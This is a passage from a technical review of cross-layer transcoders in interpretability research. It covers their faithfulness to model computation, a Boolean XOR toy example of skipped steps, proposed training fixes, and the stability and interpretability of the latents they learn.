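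In image models, the two kinds of transcoder behaved similarly. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) used CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written labels. They replaced MLPs in its 12-layer image transformer with transcoders and let the errors pass from layer to layer. The table gives the percentage of images CLIP classified correctly with the MLPs replaced at every token.

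| Image collection | Original model | Last five layers, PLTs / CLT | All layers, PLTs / CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7 | 61.1 / 62.1 | 53.9 / 51.1 |
| COCO | 43.1 | 43.0 / 43.1 | 39.5 / 39.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4 | 80.0 / 80.4 | 70.1 / 68.9 |

The CLT was slightly ahead when it replaced only the last five layers and slightly behind when it replaced all of them. A wrong activation at an early layer may do more harm in a CLT, because the latent writes directly to every later MLP's output.

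Chatzoudis and colleagues also measured how much of each predicted output came from latents at each layer. An image transformer has one token for each patch of the image, plus a special token that collects information about the whole image. On patch tokens, most of each layer's predicted output came from latents at that same layer, so a CLT's extra decoders contribute little there and it has little to gain over PLTs. On the special token, the contributions came from many layers.

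These shares depend on the dictionary as well as the model, because a CLT can often use either an early latent or a late one to write the same thing. The accuracy test doesn't measure the size or length of circuits, so a CLT could still give simpler graphs for these models.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) used CLTs to study how models handle several languages. They trained small language models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They scored each latent by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages, from 0 if it was active in only one to 1 if it was equally active in all five.

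In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. A model trained without any English showed the same pattern, so the shared middle layers do not depend on English as a common language. Changing a small set of latents in the last layers could replace one output language with another, which suggests that these latents help determine the output language.

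The fall in the last layers may partly come from the CLT itself. If a late MLP amplifies a feature that all five languages share, a CLT can attribute that amplification to a latent in the middle of the model. The latents that read at late layers then only need to account for what is new there, such as the choice of language. PLTs would need latents for the shared feature at the late layers too, so the same model might show a smaller fall with PLTs.

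### Open tools and larger models

Because CLTs were expensive, they stayed mostly within a few companies at first. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode published replications and extensions of circuit tracing. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced them along with open-source CLTs and training code. McDougall and colleagues later released transcoders for every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, but CLTs only for the two smallest, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

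In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present a library for training CLTs, labelling their latents automatically and producing attribution graphs. They used it to train a CLT with 65,536 latents at each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Compression reduced the storage needed for the training activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These are higher than the values for Anthropic's research model, but the models, prompts and numbers of active latents all differ.

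Draye and colleagues also tried training a CLT directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy. Researchers therefore still train CLTs to reconstruct MLP outputs and hope that this produces good graphs.

The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues released for Qwen3-8B in November 2026 covers a much larger model. Its main novelty is that all 36 layers share one budget of 360 active latents per token. Compared with a CLT that activates exactly ten latents at every layer, sharing the budget lowered the unexplained variance only slightly, from 27.6% to 27.1%, and raised the replacement score from 0.58 to 0.62.

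The CLT divided its budget of active latents unevenly across layers. Layer 16, in the hard-to-reconstruct middle of the model, had an average of 14.4 active latents, while the last layer had 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues explain that latents from earlier layers already reconstruct part of what the last layers write. On many tokens, a graph from this CLT will therefore contain no latent that reads at the last layer, even though the MLP there still computes its output from the residual stream.

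## Whether cross-layer transcoders skip steps the model takes

A CLT's graph is missing a step if the CLT has no active latent at a layer where the MLP computes something new from intermediate features. If the MLP only amplifies what earlier layers wrote, the graph loses nothing important. The fourth premise, that the model uses the units a joint dictionary recovers, depends partly on how often steps are missing in this way.

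### Why accurate reconstruction is not enough

A description is faithful to the extent that it matches the steps the original model takes, not just its outputs. Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by very different steps (*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*). SAEs raise this worry less because they only describe what the activations contain. A transcoder replaces a computation, and the rule it learns may predict the right output on ordinary text but fail on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with no error on its training data could have learned a different function from the model's.

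Per-layer transcoders can diverge only so far from the model's steps, because each one has to reproduce the model's state after a single nonlinear step. Olah suggests that if a sorting program had to match another program's memory after every operation, the two would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder has to match the same series of states, but it can compute a late state directly from an early one. So it can get every intermediate result right and still be wrong about which earlier results the model used to compute each one.

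### What perturbation tests confirm

One way to check a graph is to change the original model and see whether the effects match those the graph predicts. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each latent in a graph in turn and measured how much the activations of later latents changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72. Influence summed over all paths also predicted a latent's effect on the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. So a strong influence in the graph usually corresponds to a strong effect in the model. However, the correlation was calculated without signs, so it doesn't show whether the graph distinguishes excitation from inhibition.

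Removing a CLT latent is difficult because it writes to many layers. In the model, what it writes to layer 2 may cause what it writes to layer 3, so subtracting both during a normal run could count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by computing the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, holding the MLPs at those values, and letting the later layers run normally. For the correlation, the range was the latent's own layer and the next two.

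This procedure can't detect a step that the CLT skips within the range. Suppose layer 3 of the model computes feature B, and layer 4 uses B to compute feature C, but the CLT has a single latent at layer 3 that writes both. Removing that latent removes both B and C, whether or not the model needs B to compute C, so any later latent that reads C responds as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues make the related point that direct edges are almost guaranteed to pass, because the intervention uses the same vectors that define the edge. Effects that pass through other latents provide the real test of the graph's predictions.

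They also compared the whole local replacement model with the original. They perturbed both in the same way, for example by changing an early latent, and measured the resulting change in the residual stream at each later layer. One layer after the intervention, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the change in the local replacement model was roughly the right size there, and the error was mostly in its direction. The discrepancies compounded over more layers. The size of the change became badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries, possibly because the local replacement model doesn't recompute the normalisation factors.

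PLTs did about as well as the CLT on direction. Their error was smaller one layer after the intervention, but in the largest dictionaries it then grew slightly faster than the CLT's. If skipped steps were the main source of the CLT's errors, PLTs should have a clear advantage. They may lose that advantage because their paths are longer and errors can enter at each step.

The case studies show that CLTs keep some intermediate steps. In the acronym example, suppressing the latents for a word also suppressed those for writing its initial. Suppressing the latents for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened a group of latents for writing "DA". These checks are coarse, though. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several latents at once, tried different ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. To change the output, they often had to push latents to negative multiples of their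 original activations.

### A Boolean circuit with a missing step

Nobody knows the true steps of a language model, so Lange, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), began with a small network whose weights they set by hand. It computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Each input is 1 or −1, which gives 16 possible combinations. The network has two MLPs and no attention. The first MLP has four neurons:

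$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second MLP has one neuron, which reads these four results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The sum $e + f$ is therefore 1 exactly when $a$ and $b$ differ, and $g + h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$.

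| Inputs | Combinations | $e + f$ | $g + h$ | $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only $a$ and $b$ differ | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only $c$ and $d$ differ | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a multi-step circuit because the second layer transforms features that the first layer wrote. If the second neuron can't read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, it returns ReLU(−1) = 0 for every input, and the network is wrong in all four cases where the answer is "true".

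Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 inputs, with 32 latents available at each layer. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both MLPs perfectly with only eight latents, all at the first layer. Together, these latents form a lookup table from the inputs to the answer. Four corresponded to the four input combinations where the answer is "true", and wrote both the intermediate results and the final one. The other four each detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the matching intermediate results.

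PLTs trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly. But their second-layer latents read only the directions of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

The CLT needs several latents for the "true" cases because no single latent can compute XOR. A latent applies a threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs. The weighted sums for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same total as those for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a latent with a threshold of zero that is active on both of the first two must be active on at least one of the others. But a latent can detect one "true" case. For example, ReLU($a - b + c - d - 3$) is 1 when $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1, and 0 otherwise. Three more latents, which reverse the sign of $a - b$, of $c - d$, or of both, detect the other "true" cases, and the sum of all four latents equals $i$ on all 16 inputs.

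In a graph made from such latents, the inputs connect directly to the answer, and the XORs don't affect it. Erasing the XORs between the two layers would break the real network but leave the cross-layer transcoder's prediction of $i$ unchanged.

### Why training favours the shortcut

The CLT's sparsity penalty, which favours merging latents, also favours this shortcut. Having an already strongly active latent write to another layer adds little to the penalty, whereas a separate latent at that layer would add a penalty of its own. In a CLT that instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents, the extra write does not count towards that number.

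The main drawback of a shortcut is that it can need many more latents. Suppose two intermediate features each have 50 possible triggers and a later layer detects when both features are present. A two-step description needs about 101 latents, one for each trigger and one for the combination. A lookup table may need 50 × 50 = 2,500. The sparsity penalty does little to discourage the table, because only one of its latents has to be active at a time, but a dictionary of limited size has room for only a few such tables. Skipping should therefore be most common where a few frequent combinations cover most cases, as in memorised or formulaic text. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger problems, in which case the CLT would have to keep more of the intermediate steps.

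A CLT cannot skip every step of addition by using a single latent. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if a latent reads two numbers directly and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" in general. Their CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku instead contains intermediate lookup latents, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. When they suppressed the latents for the final digit of one of the numbers, the rest of the final-digit path weakened as expected from the graph, while the path for the sum's approximate size stayed mostly intact.

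### Signs of skipping in language models

If the penalty leads CLTs to skip steps, their activity should shift towards the early layers. Lange and colleagues tested this by training a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small, each with 10,000 latents per layer and about 12 to 15 active per layer on average. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. In the PLTs, the number was similar across layers, even though the team trained them on one combined loss. The difference therefore probably comes from the cross-layer writes and not from some layers being harder to reconstruct.

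But a perfectly faithful CLT could show the same shift, because it needs only one early latent for a feature that later layers amplify. L0 alone therefore doesn't show whether a CLT has merged copies of a feature or skipped steps. CLTs also don't always concentrate their active latents in the first layers. The one for Qwen3-8B had more than an even share of them at layer 16, in the middle of the model.

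Lange and colleagues also compared PLT and CLT attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using a mix of memorised passages, their own prompts and random sentences from the internet. They added up the positive edges in each graph, layer by layer, to see where support for the most likely next token came from. With PLTs the total grew roughly in proportion to depth, but with the CLT nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

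The concentration is striking, but the comparison has a serious confound. The PLTs came from Gemma Scope and the CLT from a different team, so the two may differ in training data, size and sparsity as well as in design. There is also no ground truth for how Gemma computes these tokens. Lange and colleagues give the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another, and they still call the evidence from real language models preliminary in the version of the work for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

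Another approach is to test a CLT on a task whose mechanism is already partly known. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 11. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones, across a wide range of starting years. Goodfire's CLT also had latents that promote larger numbers, but some did so for a much narrower range of starting years than the neurons. One contributed only when the starting year ended in 11, and another only when it ended in a number from 6 to 14.

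The narrow latents look like entries in a lookup table. But Goodfire chose them by their influence on the single prompt with 1711, and suggests that more prompts might reveal a cleaner circuit. Goodfire also didn't compare the results with PLTs, so they don't show whether cross-layer writes or sparse training in general made the latents narrow.

### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The MIT licence, a common software licence, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Lange and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the text up to "and/or" and traced why it predicts "sell", once with PLTs and once with the CLT.

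In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents together push the probability of "sell" to nearly 100%. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling", and the other promotes present-tense verbs. The second group receives input from the verbs earlier in the list and from latents for software and legal contexts. On this account, the model uses general knowledge of grammar, and memorisation only adjusts the result.

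The CLT graph has a latent that promotes forms of "sell" as output and another that is active on the commas in this particular list. Both receive most of their input from latents at layers 0 and 1, which either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the present-tense group in this graph. The graph suggests pure memorisation, with no role for general grammar.

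They then tested whether the present-tense latents represent something general. The latents were active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and were active in none of 20 control prompts. Setting them to −0.7 times their usual activation changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention had a similar effect on a made-up licence that the model can't have memorised.

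This is good evidence that the later part of the model responds to a general signal for verb tense, but it doesn't show how the model produces that signal when it reads the real licence. The late-layer MLPs might compute it from grammatical features written by the middle layers, as in the PLT graph, or directly from the identities of the words, as in the CLT graph. One could test this by removing the middle layers' output from the late-layer MLPs' input. The tense signal should disappear if the PLT account is right and survive if the CLT account is right.

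Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT may be correct in this case and that the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the PLTs. The example may also be hard for CLTs in general. Lange mentions that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, which should be the simplest, and that the team couldn't explain why.

### Whether a skipped step matters

Some readers questioned whether the Boolean example shows a real fault. If a CLT gives the right answer for every possible input, it isn't obvious what is lost when the CLT computes that answer in one step instead of two. One reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on inputs outside the training distribution.

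The toy network does allow such a test if we give it an input other than 1 or −1. Take $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$. The first neuron returns $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 + 1 - 1) = 2$, and the other three return 0. The second layer then returns $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$, so the network outputs "true" even though $c$ and $d$ are equal. The largest of the four lookup latents described above is ReLU(3 + 0 − 3) = 0, so together they output "false". The two circuits therefore disagree on this input, although they agree on all 16 training inputs.

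Lange agrees that a faithful replacement should behave like the model on new data, but thinks faithfulness requires more than that. Two programs could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their answers would always match, but a description of how one works would be wrong about the other.

Which requirement matters depends on the purpose of the graph. A replacement that behaves like the model on unfamiliar text is enough to predict what the model will do there, but finding out whether the model calculates an answer or recalls it requires a graph that shows the model's own steps. An intermediate latent in a CLT graph that also passes an intervention test is useful evidence that the model takes a step, though the absence of such a latent is only weak evidence that the model skips it.

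### Unfaithful transcoders within one layer

Transcoders can be unfaithful even if they never write to another layer. Olah showed this with a single MLP that computes $y_j = |x_j|$ using two neurons for each coordinate, one for positive values and one for negative values.

In the training data, each coordinate is usually either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the same units as the MLP. Olah then repeated one input in the data, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. When $p$ made up just 5% of the examples, the transcoder learned a latent that was active specifically on $p$ and output all of $p$. The MLP has no such unit and treats $p$ like any other input.

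Sparsity again favours memorisation, because reconstructing $p$ from the MLP's own units would take three active latents, one for each coordinate that equals 1, while the memorised latent does it alone. Memorisation required both repeated data and a sparsity penalty, and the amount depended on the product of the two.

The memorised latent gives the right answer on $p$ but responds wrongly to small changes in the input. Suppose it computes ReLU($x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2$), which is 1 on $p$, and writes that value to the first three outputs. If $x_1$ rises by 0.1, the MLP raises only $y_1$, but the latent raises all three outputs by 0.1. Its Jacobian at $p$, the matrix of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input, therefore differs from the MLP's.

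To correct the transcoder, Olah added a penalty for any mismatch between the two Jacobians. This removed the memorised latent, but some other latents remained slightly rotated. The full penalty would take a lot of compute in a real model, but comparing responses to small random changes approximates it with much less. Olah warns that a transcoder could lower the penalty artificially through latents that have large weights but are barely active. The match also shouldn't be perfect, because in superposition each neuron helps represent many features, and part of the MLP's Jacobian comes from features irrelevant to the current input.

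Existing per-layer transcoders fall short by this measure too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* computed the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of six Gemma Scope transcoders and those of the MLPs they replace, in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons. Latents that closely matched single neurons accounted for almost all of the transcoders' agreement with the MLP.

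Training on a computation can still recover more of the true mechanism than training on activations alone. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared a transcoder with an SAE on a test model whose true mechanism was known. The vectors the transcoder learned to write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the SAE. The test didn't include a CLT.

Sparse training can also break up a smooth mechanism into special cases. In their joint replication of circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues note evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. But attribution graphs of addition mostly contain lookup latents for particular combinations. The graphs may match the model on each prompt and still miss the general method, which would be a problem for PLTs as well as CLTs. So when CLT and PLT graphs disagree,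 the PLT graph isn't automatically correct.

### Proposed fixes

Lange and colleagues think the most promising first experiment is to replace the joint norm in the sparsity penalty with summed norms, so that a latent no longer gets a reduced penalty for writing to many layers.

This works as intended only if the rest of the penalty is linear. Suppose the summed norm stays inside the tanh function and a latent that writes to one layer has a penalty of $\lambda \tanh 2$, or about $0.96\lambda$. Writing an equally long vector to a second layer raises the penalty to $\lambda \tanh 4$, an increase of about $0.04\lambda$, while a separate latent would add another $0.96\lambda$. Summed norms would make more difference for weakly active latents, for which tanh is nearly linear. In an informal trial, one researcher trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with summed norms and saw little change in how L0 was spread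 across layers. Using summed norms also made the decoder norms vary more, so the constant inside the tanh was harder to set.

Another proposal limits each latent to a window of nearby layers, such as the next five. In an 80-layer model this would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, so training would take much less compute. It should prevent the longest jumps, including those from layer 0 to the end of the model. But the CLT in the Boolean example skips a step between two neighbouring layers, and any window that covers both would allow it. A window also brings back some duplication, because a feature that all 80 layers amplify would need at least 16 latents. Lindsey and colleagues list limiting the range of layers as an open question for CLTs, along with what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

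Lange and colleagues also suggest penalising large differences in L0 between layers, or rewarding latents whose activations follow those of real neurons at each layer. The penalty could force the CLT to learn spurious latents for a layer that does very little. They had not systematically tested any of these changes.

Jacobian matching could in principle detect the skipped step in the Boolean example. When the answer is "true", a small increase in $e$ raises the second MLP's output by the same amount, but if the first-layer latents stay fixed, it doesn't change the CLT's prediction for that MLP. The same mismatch appears whenever one early latent stands in for a later MLP that amplifies a feature, so penalising it would also discourage the merging that makes CLT graphs short.

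Training the whole replacement model to match the original's output can make it less faithful. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained PLTs and CLTs this way for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. During training, some transcoders received clean inputs from the original model, and others received inputs that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The researchers then tested each kind under both conditions. A transcoder that copies what its MLP does should work about equally well in both. The table gives the rise in cross-entropy with all four MLPs replaced.

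| Replacement | Tested with clean inputs | Tested with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained with earlier errors learn to compensate for those errors as well as imitate the MLPs. PLTs and CLTs showed the same pattern, so cross-layer writing was not the cause. The result applies to training on the final output, whereas researchers normally train CLTs to reconstruct each MLP's output. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned PLTs with skip connections for GPT-2 partly on the model's final output. The replacement model's predictions moved closer to the original's, but its replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

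Bushnaq and colleagues propose the alternative in the last row of the table, which splits the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. Their method trains the pieces so that only a few matter on each input and the rest can be removed in any combination without much effect. Because the pieces run through the original layers and nonlinear functions, an early piece can't write a later MLP's result directly the way a CLT latent can.

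The method has its own limits. When an optimiser searched for the most harmful way to remove supposedly unimportant pieces, the divergence from the original model's output rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search isn't necessarily desirable. Each piece also belongs to a single weight matrix, so a feature that spans several layers is again split into pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to cluster these into larger components but rarely used it, because the pieces were usually interpretable on their own.

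## Whether the recovered units are cleaner

Latents can be clean in several senses. A dictionary may have only one latent for each feature. Each latent may have a single meaning that a person can state, at a level of generality that suits the analysis. A second training run may find the same latents. Changing a latent may affect the model as the latent's description predicts. A dictionary can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. If it had one latent for every exact phrase in its training text, it would contain no duplicates and every latent would be easy to describe, but none would help explain how the model handles a new sentence.

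The strongest argument for joint dictionaries is that they reduce duplication across layers. With the same total number of latents, a crosscoder fits a model's layers better than separate SAEs do, and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) doesn't need a separate Copenhagen latent at each layer. The evidence on the other criteria is more mixed.

### Readable meaning

Ameisen and colleagues used a language model to score how interpretable latents are on two measures. Latents from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) scored higher on both than latents from per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Both kinds scored well above the model's own neurons, even after the researchers set weak neuron activations to zero. This is the best direct evidence that joining layers makes latents easier to interpret. But part of the lead may come from dictionary size. Scores rose as CLTs grew, and a CLT has fewer duplicate latents, so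 it is in effect larger than a set of PLTs with the same total number of latents.

There is no comparable result for crosscoders. Lindsey and colleagues had only an informal impression that crosscoder latents were about as interpretable as SAE latents. In Demou and colleagues' probing tests, single latents from standard crosscoders did worse than those from SAEs in three of four models.

A readable description can also be wrong. Few concepts in ordinary language allow an exhaustive check, but Ameisen and colleagues could check their descriptions for addition because 10,000 prompts cover every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on example texts alone. For example, they had labelled one latent as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it actually responds to a number ending in 6 being added to a number ending in 9.

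Shi and colleagues describe a test in which annotators looked for a shared pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction in BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. A clear pattern among a latent's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the latent matches something the model represents.

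### The right level of generality

A latent can be easy to interpret and still be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a CLT latent that was active on all of them, as a general latent for writing "during" would be. Each latent they found was active on only some of the prompts. Larger CLTs scored better on interpretability, but their latents seemed less general. The scores may have improved because narrow latents are easier to describe.

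There is little reason to expect joint training to prevent this kind of splitting. Copies of a feature at different layers are active on the same tokens, so replacing them with one latent lowers the sparsity penalty. Latents for different uses of "during" are active on different tokens, so merging them would leave just as many latents active on each token and would not lower the penalty.

Ameisen and colleagues work around the problem by grouping related latents by hand. In the acronym example, the group for writing "D" contains six latents and the group for writing "A" only one. This is slow and probably loses information. Different members of a group may also be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues proposed joint training partly to avoid grouping latents afterwards, but a CLT still requires a lot of it.

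A smaller CLT would have more general latents but would capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues think researchers probably need a hierarchical dictionary that contains both broad and narrow latents.

It is also unclear how many latents a model has. Shi and colleagues point to a comparison that Bushnaq and colleagues ran on their four-layer language model. For both PLTs and CLTs, the larger of the two dictionaries tested had more latents in use. In the parameter decomposition, the number of pieces in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 while the number available varied by a factor of eight. If transcoders were finding a fixed set of units in the model, one would expect the number of latents in use to level off too.

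### Stability across training runs

If a latent corresponds to something in the model, a dictionary trained from a different random seed should find it again. For SAEs, this seems to happen less as the dictionary grows. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 91.8% of latents matched between two runs when the SAEs had 512 latents, 87.0% when they had 4,096, and 54.5% when they had 32,768, though the largest SAEs also had 64 latents active at a time instead of 32. The information captured by the latents may be more stable than the individual latents, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents covered much the same subspace in every run.

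There is almost no evidence about joint dictionaries. In the seed test on crosscoders for two layers of Pythia-1.4B, most latents reappeared, but very few of the top 50 did. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test for a crosscoder that covers more layers, or for any CLT.

It is hard to guess whether joint dictionaries would learn more consistent latents across runs than single-layer ones. Having to fit many layers at once could make the latents vary less. But a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can often attribute the same contribution to an early latent or a late one, and two runs might attribute it differently.

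### Neurons in disguise

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) reports discouraging results from a seed test of PLTs and argues that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise".

The method compares each latent with the neurons of the MLP that the transcoder imitates. The comparison covers 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. A neuron reads along one direction and writes along another, just as a latent does with its encoder and decoder vectors. In these models a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the direction it reads depends on the sign, so each neuron counts as two units. A latent counts as neuron-like if both of its vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron.

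Neuron-like latents were scarce in most early layers but accounted for over half of all latent activity in late ones. In the late layers of the Gemma models, they made up 5.9% of the dictionary at 1 billion parameters and 37.1% at 27 billion. Their share of the activity rose from 57.9% to 82.8%.

They were also the latents most likely to be found again in a run with a different seed. The table shows results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A latent counts as found again if both of its vectors have a close match in the other run.

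| Latents in the transcoder | Found again with another seed | Of these, neuron-like |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

The largest transcoder had about 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only 2.2 times as many stable ones. Its 22,000 stable latents barely exceed the 20,480 units that the MLP's neurons provide. Many of the other latents had hardly moved from their random starting values, but this depends on the training method. In a transcoder with a different activation rule, most of the latents in use had moved a long way.

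Some latents that don't resemble a neuron still seem useful. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the latent and the neuron that best detected it. In its strongest example, the latent was active on the phrase itself for 75.6% of the phrases, and the neuron for almost none. A transcoder also had latents for the word "red" that combined a few neurons, each of which also responded to other things, such as "transparent" or "teddy". The paper leaves open whether the model itself represents such concepts as units.

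The main results cover only PLTs, but an appendix gives a preliminary analysis of two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It measures how much of each latent's squared decoder length lies in later layers, and how closely its encoder vector matches the nearest neuron. In every layer shown, latents that wrote more to later layers tended to match their nearest neuron less closely, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Most latents unlike any neuron had over 80% of their squared decoder length in later layers.

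The paper takes this as a preliminary sign that a CLT's cross-layer writes are unfaithful to the model. But the same correlation would appear if the model's layers did compute features jointly. If neurons in five layers each compute part of a feature, the CLT latent that represents all of them should write mostly to later layers and should not closely match any single neuron in the first of those layers. The appendix compares only weights, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

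### Predictable effects

Changing a clean latent should also change the model's behavior in the way the latent's description suggests. Lange and colleagues hoped that CLTs would make steering easier, because each feature has one latent instead of a copy at every layer, but they often found it harder. In nearly every test by Kaneko and colleagues, using a separate dictionary at every layer produced the largest steering effects.

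It is difficult to choose how many layers to change when intervening on a CLT latent. If an experimenter changes its output at only a few layers, the rest of what it represents remains in the model. Changing it over many layers holds the MLP outputs there constant, which overwrites the indirect effects that the experimenter wants to observe.

The size of an effect is also hard to predict. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues had to suppress the latent for writing "A" several times as strongly as other groups to get a clear effect. When they switched on a latent that was inactive on a prompt, they often needed values well above its usual range. They suspect that a single latent captures only part of the mechanism it describes.

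The weights between latents also don't reliably predict which ones influence each other. Ameisen and colleagues computed the connections from 1,000 CLT latents involved in addition to all other latents, and counted how often each connected pair was active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the strongest one in a million positive connections, a substantial share joined latents that were never active together. These connections are probably interference from superposition, so researchers still need to check connections on real text even when the latents span several layers.

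Dictionary size again involves a tradeoff. The largest CLTs had the best interpretability scores, but the effects of changing a latent in their replacement models pointed in slightly less accurate directions than in smaller CLTs.

### The literal model and a simplified equivalent

Whether these imperfections matter depends partly on what the dictionary is meant to describe. Lindsey and colleagues see each step from neurons to SAEs to crosscoders as hiding accidental details of a circuit's layout, but also as taking the description further from what the model actually does. If researchers add the dictionary's errors back in, the simplified model has the same activations as the original at every layer, and in that sense the two are isomorphic.

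The ten-layer AND network shows why a simplified equivalent can be the better description. Its neurons never read one another's outputs, so moving all of them to different layers would not change which ANDs the network computes or how each one works. The move would completely change a description organised by layer, but it would not affect a joint dictionary with one latent per AND. Lindsey and colleagues think it quite plausible that such gains in clarity will outweigh the losses.

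In the Boolean network with two XORs, the CLT's lookup table reproduces every activation on all 16 inputs but leaves out that the second layer depends on the results of the first. Adding the errors back in would not reveal the problem, because there are no errors.

We should therefore judge a simplified description by which changes to the model it can still predict. Ignoring layers is misleading where blocking the signals passed between them changes the result, and safe elsewhere. A single CLT for a language model probably contains both kinds of case.

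### Model structure or immature methods

Researchers disagree about why sparse dictionaries fall short. Some blame the structure of the models. If models carry and compute features across layers, a single-layer dictionary will fail however well it is trained. Joint dictionaries should then keep an advantage even as per-layer training improves, and single-layer dictionaries should fail worst on features that span many layers.

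The other view is that the methods are immature, and in particular that the training objective rewards the wrong solutions. If so, the same faults should appear within a single layer, and even on artificial data with very simple features. Joint dictionaries should have them too, and better training should reduce them without covering more layers.

An experiment by Shi and colleagues is good evidence that the objective can cause splitting by itself. The data had no structure beyond two overlapping clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Yet a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary with two latents, across a wide range of penalty weights.

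| Finding | View it favours | Why |
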